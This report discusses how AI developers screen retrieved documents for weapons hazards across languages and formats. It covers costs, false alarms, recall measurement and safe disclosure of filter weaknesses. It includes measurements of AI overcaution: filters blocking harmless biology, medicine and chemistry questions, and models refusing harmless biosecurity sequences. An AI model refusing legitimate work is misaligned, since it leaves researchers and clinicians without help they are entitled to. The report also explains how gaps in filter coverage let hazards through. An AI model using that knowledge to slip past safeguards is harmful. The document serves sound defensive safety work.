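Mistral, a French AI company, charges $0.04 per million tokens for a classifier. Mistral Large, one of its general models, could do the translating for $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. According to Eden AI, which sells access to AI services, Mistral's OCR 4 costs $4 per 1,000 pages. Mistral bills speech by the minute, at an assumed rate of half a cent.

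| Step | Documents | Cost per document | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1,000 | $0.0006 | $0.60 |
| Translation | 120 | $0.03 | $3.60 |
| OCR | 60 | $0.08 | $4.80 |
| Transcription | 20 | $0.25 | $5.00 |
| All steps | | | $14.00 |

Classifying the 800 typed English papers alone would cost about $0.50. Covering the other 200 documents makes the bill nearly 30 times as large.

Other assumptions would change the total considerably. Syftly's *Cheapest OCR API* (2026) lists basic OCR from Google, Amazon and Microsoft at about $1.50 per 1,000 pages, and extraction of tables and layout at 5 to 25 times more. Translating a longer document, such as a typical research PDF of 125,000 tokens, would cost $0.25 instead of $0.03. Mistral halves its prices for work that can be delayed, but that discount usually wouldn't apply when a user is waiting for an answer.

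Whether $14 is a lot depends on the price of the browsing model. Screening 30 of these papers for one task would cost about $0.42. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. Reading the 30 papers with that model would cost $3.60, so screening would add about 12%. Reading them with Mistral Large would cost about $0.23, a little over half the cost of screening them.

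Escalation can reduce part of this cost. If a cheap multilingual classifier checked the 120 foreign-language papers first and flagged 5.5% of them, the company would translate about seven papers and spend $0.20 instead of $3.60. Recall would then depend on how well that classifier worked in each language. Escalation would save less on scans and recordings, because they need OCR or transcription before a text classifier can check them. The company could also store its verdict on each public file and reuse it when another user's task fetches the same file.

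### Fifty false alarms for each hazard

Suppose one retrieved page in 10,000 is hazardous and the filter's false positive rate is 0.5%. In a million pages, 100 are hazardous and 999,900 are harmless:

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false alarms

5,000 ÷ 100 = 50 false alarms for each hazardous page

If the filter catches only 80 of the 100 hazardous pages, it raises about 62 false alarms for each one it catches. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 420 hours to check them all.

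Higher recall can't bring the ratio below 50 to 1, so the false positive rate has to fall. At 0.05%, the ratio would be 5 to 1. Anthropic's successor system refused that share of requests, but most of the requests it screened were probably unrelated to hazardous subjects, and filtering scientific papers would be harder. A second check that cleared nine in ten of the false alarms would also cut the ratio from 50 to 5.

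The ratio of false alarms to hazards depends just as much on where the filter runs. If a topic classifier first selects pages on dangerous subjects, and one in 100 of those is hazardous, the same 0.5% rate produces only about one false alarm for every two hazards.

### A higher false positive rate in one language

Now suppose the false positive rate is 0.5% in English and 5% in Swahili, and 2% of retrieved pages are in Swahili. The overall rate is:

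0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.59%

A developer who watched only the average false-alarm rate would hardly notice the difference between languages. But if errors are independent, a task that uses 30 documents has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in English and a 79% chance in Swahili. The tenfold difference in per-document rates behind these figures is deliberately large, but HaloGuard's small model did flag harmless prompts about three times as often in its Indic group as in English.

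If the product refuses the whole request after a flag, most research tasks in Swahili fail. If it drops the flagged document without telling the user, the answer may rest on the remaining English sources. A nurse who asked about local treatment guidelines could then get advice written for another country's hospitals. Users who can't switch to English have the fewest alternatives.

Raising the threshold for Swahili would reduce false alarms but increase misses, so a second check that handles the language well is a better remedy where one exists. Developers can also protect smaller languages by setting a separate limit on false positives for each language when they tune a filter. This would adapt the method of Sharma and colleagues, who looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives on sets of ordinary requests below fixed limits. A single limit on the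 average across languages would allow the Swahili rate in this example.

### Delay, labelling and privacy

Wider coverage also adds delay. Eden AI lists OCR 4's speed as up to 2,000 pages per minute. At that speed, 30 scans of 20 pages each would take 18 seconds, not counting translation. A vision model on a single workstation, like the one in Yasuno's tests, would take far longer. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoning model alongside the main model so that users don't have to wait for it. But a browsing agent might then act on a document before the safety model has finished checking it.

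Expert judgement is harder to obtain than computing power. If two experts each reviewed 1,000 test documents at ten minutes per document, one language would take about 333 hours of work and 20 languages about 6,700. Each expert would have to know the language and the science, and for some languages very few people know both. Synthetic examples like those in *Constitutional Classifiers* reduce the work, but someone still has to check that a translated example is as hazardous as the original.

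The work continues after launch. To reduce false alarms in the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still caught harmful content. A developer that covers 20 languages would have to repeat the check for harmful content in each language.

Uploaded files may contain private material, such as patient records or unpublished research. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes a policy that took effect in June 2026, under which the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose agreements said it would keep nothing. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its staff can read a conversation only if a check flags it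 for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A false alarm can therefore expose a harmless file to a human reviewer, and this risk is higher for people who work in languages with more false alarms.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes an alternative that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic let eligible customers use some of these models without data retention until the new system was ready. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November.

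### Blocked work in medicine and research

False alarms fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles the hazard. An anonymous test, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 when its biology filter was still very broad. The filter blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
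| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Fifteen questions per subject give only a rough rate, and Anthropic has since greatly reduced these blocks. But after the August 2026 update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

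Refusals can also hinder biosecurity work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well three Claude models could screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess slightly more of the toxins than Claude Opus 4.8 did (82.8% compared with 76.4%), but nearly six times as many of the harmless sequences (37.6% compared with 6.6%). Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of either. The refusals in the college defence competition showed that security researchers have a similar problem.

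The loss in performance can be small when averaged over many tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened, and for a virologist they could intervene on nearly every task.

### Which formats to cover first

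A developer with a limited budget could try to cover every format, concentrate on the formats where hazards are most likely, or leave most documents unscreened and rely on other controls.

The best argument for covering every format is that conversion costs very little compared with a catastrophe. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, whatever the format, a developer has to convert 10,000 documents to examine one hazard. At the prices above, that costs $300 for foreign papers, $800 for scans and $2,500 for recordings. Even $2,500 is trivial if the document could help someone kill thousands of people. With full coverage, the developer also doesn't have to guess where hazards are, and people can't turn to an unchecked format.

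False alarms are the main argument against wider coverage. A filter that works as well on recordings as on English text would still produce 50 false alarms for each hazard, and current video guards work much less well. A filter that covers a format badly could block a lot of harmless material and catch few hazards.

That is a reason to be selective, and so is the shortage of experts. A developer can rank formats by the number of hazards that would reach the user:

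expected misses = documents retrieved × share that are hazardous × share the model can use × share the filter misses

Suppose a product retrieves 120,000 foreign papers a month, of which one in 10,000 is hazardous. If the model can use 90% of the hazardous papers and the filter misses half of those, about 5.4 usable hazardous papers get through each month. The product also retrieves 20,000 recordings a month, of which one in 100,000 is hazardous. If the model can use half of the hazardous recordings and the filter misses 90% of those, about 0.09 get through. The foreign papers deserve attention first, even though the filter is worse at recordings.

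The weakness of this approach is that the developer has to estimate how common hazards are in formats its filter has never been able to read. Converting a small random sample of each format would help, but a sample of 1,000 recordings would probably contain no hazards, even if one in 10,000 were hazardous. The estimates could also go out of date if people learned which formats the filter left out.

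Screening the model's answers avoids much of this guesswork, because one check can cover every kind of source. It also doesn't block harmless documents before the model reads them. Anthropic's successor system, which reads requests and answers together, shows that this can take little compute.

Vetted access reduces the disruption that a strict output filter causes to legitimate users. Anthropic exempts some users from its output classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. Life scientists and security teams can also apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes.

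Answer screening is weakest when the answer is in the same language or format as the document, and vetting depends on knowing who the user is. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, those researchers had concealed their location and the purpose of their work. Vetting can also shut out honest people, such as a doctor at a small clinic who can't easily document an institution's security practices.

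Screening answers is the best first step because it takes the least computation and works for every source format. Translation and OCR are probably the next best step, starting with documents on sensitive subjects, where hazards are common enough to justify the false alarms. Developers can already afford to check transcripts of recordings, but a video guard that wrongly flags half of harmless videos would harm users more than its computing bill would harm the developer.

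## Measuring recall by language and format without hazardous test sets

To decide which formats to cover first, a developer has to know how much hazardous material the filter misses in each one. Measuring this directly requires documents that experts have already judged hazardous. Covering 20 languages and five formats (typed text, scans, figures, tables and recordings) would require a collection of dangerous documents in 100 versions. Anyone who stole it would get hazards already identified by experts, possibly in their own language. Developers therefore test filters on substitutes, which can give misleading results.

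### Anthropic's training-data filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information about CBRN weapons from training data. The team had no labelled documents for testing its classifiers, so it generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless documents were the model's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. To produce harmful ones, the team had a version of the model without the usual refusals answer questions from WMDP, the public question set that includes WMDP-Bio.

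Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written policy, was the best classifier on this test, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the team ran the small classifier on everything and tried adding the prompted one as a second step.

To compare the filters, the team trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, then tested them on WMDP questions. A good filter should lower the score. The small classifier alone lowered it, but the two-step filter slightly raised it, even though the added classifier had ranked first in the synthetic test.

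Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be easier to learn from labelled examples than to define in a prompt. The synthetic test may also have favoured the prompted classifier, because the same model wrote and judged the documents.

The team kept the small classifier alone. At the chosen threshold, the trained model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

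(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

This shows that the filter removed material that mattered, but it doesn't give the filter's recall. The remaining two-thirds could come from hazardous documents that the filter missed or from ordinary science that helps with the same questions. The team also read some of the flagged documents and agreed with the flags, which is evidence of good precision, but reading only flagged documents can't reveal what the filter missed.

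A developer could adapt this experiment to retrieval by giving a browsing model proxy questions, with and without the filter in front of its search tool. Comparing the scores would show whether the filter makes a practical difference, without relying on synthetic documents.

### Proxy documents

Public proxy content is the simplest substitute for hazardous documents. A developer can take papers like those used to create WMDP-Bio, make translated and scanned versions, and calculate recall separately for each. Even this material needs some care, since according to *Deep Ignorance*, people have to register before they can download the proxy papers.

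The developer also has to keep the test data separate from the training data. If the filter trained on an English paper and the test includes a Swahili translation of it, the filter may recognise the paper rather than the hazard. *HaloGuard 1.0* avoids this by keeping each prompt, its harmless counterpart and all their translations together in either the training data or the test data.

Proxy papers show how the filter handles the vocabulary and layout of a hazardous field. However, a filter could do well on them and still miss a hazardous document, as the synthetic test at Anthropic suggests. Translated proxies are also less representative, because a paper originally written in Swahili may use terms that no translator would choose.

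### One document in many versions

A paired test measures how much a filter's results change when the language or format changes and the content doesn't. PolyGuardPrompts allows this kind of comparison for chat prompts, since it contains the same prompts in 17 languages. For a filter that blocks cake recipes, a developer could test scans in Swahili as follows:

1. Collect 400 English recipes.
2. Translate each one into Swahili, print it and scan it, checking that the ingredients and quantities stay the same.
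3. Make a placebo copy of each English recipe with a trivial change, such as an extra space.
4. Run the filter on every version and compare each recipe's result with the result for its own English original.

Suppose the filter flags 360 of the English recipes and 300 of the Swahili scans. It flags 70 recipes only in English and 10 only as Swahili scans, so recall falls by 60 out of 400, or 15 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is:

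1.96 × √(70 + 10 − 60²/400) / 400 ≈ 4 points

The margin would be about 5 points if each language had different recipes. Adding a typed Swahili version would show how much of the loss came from translation and how much from scanning. A blank scan, like the masked samples in Omni-UBench, would show whether the format alone triggers the filter.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested agent guards with translated requests, keeping everything else byte-identical, and included a placebo and six sets of English rewordings. Rewording changed general-purpose guards' verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points more than the placebo did, and every guard whose verdicts changed at all was affected more by translation. A change of wording is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of translation.

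A few requests caused most of the changes in how often the guard blocked the agent's steps. Translating one request raised the share of steps blocked from 12% to 92%. The test had 1,220 steps but only 58 different requests, so a few unusual requests could strongly affect the result. A test of retrieved documents has the same problem if its 400 pages come from only ten books. The developer should collect many separate sources and calculate the margin of error by source, not by page.

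The developer could test a weapons filter on harmless biology papers that score close to its threshold in English, to see whether changing the language or format raises or lowers the score. Cake recipes wouldn't work for this test because they should score near zero in every version. If the filter takes a written policy as input, the developer could also replace the weapons policy with one that flags cake recipes, then test the whole system on recipes, including OCR and translation.

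### Recall on a broad topic

The topic classifier in ChatGPT agent only has to recognise biology, so a developer can measure its recall in any language without hazardous material. University libraries have plenty of harmless biology papers, and a journal's subject listing can supply the label. Unlike OpenAI's synthetic labels, these labels don't depend on a model that might share the classifier's gaps.

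If the classifier flags 96% of typed English biology papers but only 60% of scanned Swahili ones, it probably also fails to escalate many hazardous Swahili scans, which is enough reason to fix it. But high recall on biology papers doesn't show that the second stage can separate hazardous biology from the rest. Testing that still requires expert labels in each language.

### Test sets held by institutes

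A government institute may already have hazardous documents and secure places to keep them. It could run a developer's filter on those documents and return only the number caught in each language and format.

Anthropic took a related approach with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA couldn't share classified information, and Anthropic had to protect users' conversations. After a year of testing Claude in a secure environment, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, then wrote synthetic prompts to test the classifier. The NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.

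The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts in total, which means roughly 220 were concerning and 80 were harmless. With only about 80 harmless prompts, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

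In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A later check that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, which is useful evidence because the testers didn't know it was running and so couldn't have adjusted their prompts to suit it.

An institute's test can come closest to measuring recall on real hazards, but it covers only the hazards, languages and formats in the institute's collection. Outsiders also have to trust the result.

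### Auditing documents that passed

A developer can also look for misses in real traffic by having experts read a random sample of the documents the filter passed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a study of document searches, explains how to estimate recall by sampling both the documents a search returns and those it does not return.

Suppose a filter screens 100,000 Swahili papers on sensitive subjects, flagging 2,000 and passing 98,000. Experts read 200 of the flagged papers and judge 100 of them hazardous, which suggests 1,000 hazards among all the flagged papers. They then read 1,000 of the passed papers and find two hazards, which suggests 196 among all 98,000. The estimated recall is:

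1,000 / (1,000 + 196) ≈ 84%

Two hazards are too few for a precise estimate. The passed papers could plausibly contain anywhere from about 24 to 706 hazards, so recall could be between 59% and 98%, even if the figure of 1,000 is exact. If the experts had found no hazards, recall could still have been as low as 77%.

Experts could find more misses by concentrating on papers that scored just below the threshold, but only if the scores reflect how hazardous the papers are. If the filter can't read a scan, it may score a hazardous page as low as a blank one, so the audit should also include a random sample of everything that passed.

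An audit has the advantage of using the documents the product actually retrieves. It also avoids the need to assemble a hazardous collection in advance, although the developer must delete or secure any hazards the experts find.

### Estimating the total with two filters

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer can use the same method with two filters:

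N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of hazards each filter finds, m is the number both find, and N is the estimated total. Experts first have to remove false alarms, which would otherwise distort the estimate.

Suppose two cake filters screen an archive of scanned pages. Each finds 90 recipes, and 81 of those are the same:

90 × 90 / 81 = 100

Together the filters found 99 different recipes, so the estimate implies that both missed one. It also gives each filter a recall of 90%.

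*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies the formula to two sets of records and lists the conditions for using it. Being in one source must not affect the chance of being in the other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given source. Filters often break these conditions, because a page that is hard for one filter to read is usually hard for another.

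Now suppose the archive also contains 100 recipes on faded pages, where each filter finds only 20 and both find four.

| Pages | Actual recipes | Filter A | Filter B | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Faded | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| All pages together | 200 | 110 | 110 | 85 | 142 |

Applied to all the pages together, the formula undercounts the 200 recipes by 58, so each filter appears to have a recall of 77% when its true recall is 55%. Separate estimates for clear and faded pages add up to the correct total. The French study also made separate estimates for groups whose chances of appearing in the records differed.

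Separate estimates can't help if both filters miss every faded recipe, which could happen if both relied on the same OCR program. The formula then gives 100 for the whole archive, and it can't give an estimate for the faded pages because it would have to divide by zero.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that overlapping sources make such estimates too low and strongly recommends using at least three. For a filter, the third source should work as differently as possible from the other two. If they read OCR text, for example, the third could be a model that reads page images. A random expert audit is better because it selects pages independently of the filters' weaknesses, but hazards are so rare that an audit of reasonable size may find none.

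### How many documents to test

For a 95% confidence interval, the number of hazardous documents needed to measure a recall of about 0.9 to within three percentage points is:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384

Testing every combination of 20 languages and five formats would take 38,400 hazardous documents, or 384 for each of the 100 combinations. Harmless documents don't count towards these numbers. If two experts each spent ten minutes on every document, labelling would take 12,800 hours. Finding the documents in ordinary traffic would be harder still. If one in 10,000 is hazardous, someone would have to examine 3.84 million to find enough for a single combination.

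Accepting a wider margin reduces the number considerably:

| Margin of error | Documents per cell | Documents for 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 384 | 38,400 |
| 5 points | 138 | 13,800 |
| 10 points | 35 | 3,500 |

These figures assume a recall of 0.9. If recall in a cell is 0.5, measuring it to within three points takes 1,067 documents. A developer who only wants to find serious gaps needs far fewer, since 35 documents would easily distinguish a recall of 0.9 from one of 0.5.

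Using 384 proxy papers in 100 versions each would fill the cells with much less work and would work well for comparing languages and formats. But if those papers were unusually easy to recognise, measured recall would be too high in every cell, and running the filter repeatedly on the same papers wouldn't fix this. OpenAI similarly warns that in its tests of model abilities, confidence intervals based on repeated attempts at a few problems can be too narrow.

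### Pooling and priority cells

Pooling lets a developer use results from related cells to improve the estimate for a cell with few test documents. Suppose recall is 95% on typed English, 85% on typed Swahili and 80% on English scans. If the losses from language and format add up, recall on Swahili scans should be about 70%. Suppose the filter then catches ten of 20 Swahili scans in a test. Measured recall is 50%, but with so few documents the true figure could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. A pooled estimate falls between the predicted 70% and the measured 50%, perhaps at 62%, and moves closer to the measured figure as the number of scans grows.

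*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that several methods of this kind gave substantially more accurate estimates than evaluating each group separately. *Model-based metrics* (2021) found that such methods often gave much narrower confidence intervals for small groups. These methods also make the estimates depend on one another, so a mistake in one group can affect the rest.

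A developer can pool too much by using a single average for every cell. In tests of *SureMap* (2024), another method for small groups, this full pooling worked best when data was extremely scarce. Other methods did better with even modestly more data, and full pooling did poorly on small groups.

For coverage gaps, the main danger is a language-format cell with much lower recall than its neighbours. A filter might handle English scans and typed text in another language well, but use an OCR program that can't read that language's script. Recall on scans in that language would be close to zero, but pooling would pull the estimate up towards 70%. The developer should therefore test at least a few documents in every cell and look at each cell's results before pooling them.

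The rest of the budget can go to priority cells, where the most usable hazards are likely to get through. If a developer tests 384 documents in each of ten priority cells and 35 in each of the other 90, the total is 6,990, less than a fifth of the number needed to test 384 in every cell. With 100 cells, about five of the 95% confidence intervals will miss the true value. The lowest score may be due to chance, so it makes sense to retest that cell on new documents before retraining the filter.

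### What each method can certify

| Method | What it can certify | What it can't certify |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy documents | Recall on public material that resembles a hazard | Recall on real hazards |
| Paired versions | The effect of changing the language or format | Whether the filter was any good on the original |
| Broad-topic test | Whether the filter recognises the subject | Whether it can judge the danger |
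| Institute's test set | Recall on the real hazards in that collection | Recall on hazards the institute doesn't hold |
| Audit of passed documents | A limit on how many hazards get through in real traffic | Precise recall when hazards are rare |
| Two-filter estimate | A rough total, usually too low | The number of hazards that both filters are unable to detect |

A developer with a limited budget could start with paired versions and a broad-topic test, which need no hazardous material and would reveal the largest gaps. The developer could then use proxy documents to test the priority combinations of language and format, and an institute could test a few of those with real hazardous material. The audit should continue after launch because retrieved documents may come to differ from the test set.

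### Publishing results safely

A full table of recall by language and format would show an attacker where to look. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body for AI companies, suggests three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests:

- **Public:** general methods, main findings and limitations.
- **Trusted experts and agencies:** detailed methods and analysis.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses, shared only with people who need them to make decisions. Wider sharing can follow once the developer has fixed the problem or after a set time, such as 12 months.

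To make such reports more credible, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers can leave out sensitive details, but should give them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. They also say developers should report the number of test items, the uncertainty in the results, and what findings would have changed their conclusions. Both proposals are mainly about tests of what models can do, but they would suit tests of filters equally well.

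For a cake filter, the public report might give an average recall of 88% across 100 cells, with its margin of error, and state that nine cells fell short of the developer's target. It could add that documents in those cells now go to a second check. An institute that had seen the full table could confirm all of this without naming the cells.

Averages can still give a weak cell away. If a developer publishes an average of 88% for 20 languages and, elsewhere, an average of 90% for 19 of them, anyone can work out that recall in the remaining language is 50%:

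20 × 88 − 19 × 90 = 50

The same thing can happen when a developer adds a language and publishes a new average. Before releasing a figure, the developer should check what readers could calculate by combining it with earlier ones.

Secrecy also prevents users from checking whether a filter treats their language fairly, and a company could use security as an excuse to hide poor results. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as an example of what can go wrong when a company controls the evidence about its own safety. Publishing false positive rates by language would help users and give attackers less information than publishing recall would. An unusually low rate could still suggest that the filter flags almost nothing in that language, so these rates need the same check before release.

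Withholding the table also gives only temporary protection, because attackers can test languages and formats themselves. A developer that finds a serious gap should therefore immediately start sending documents in that language and format to a stricter check.
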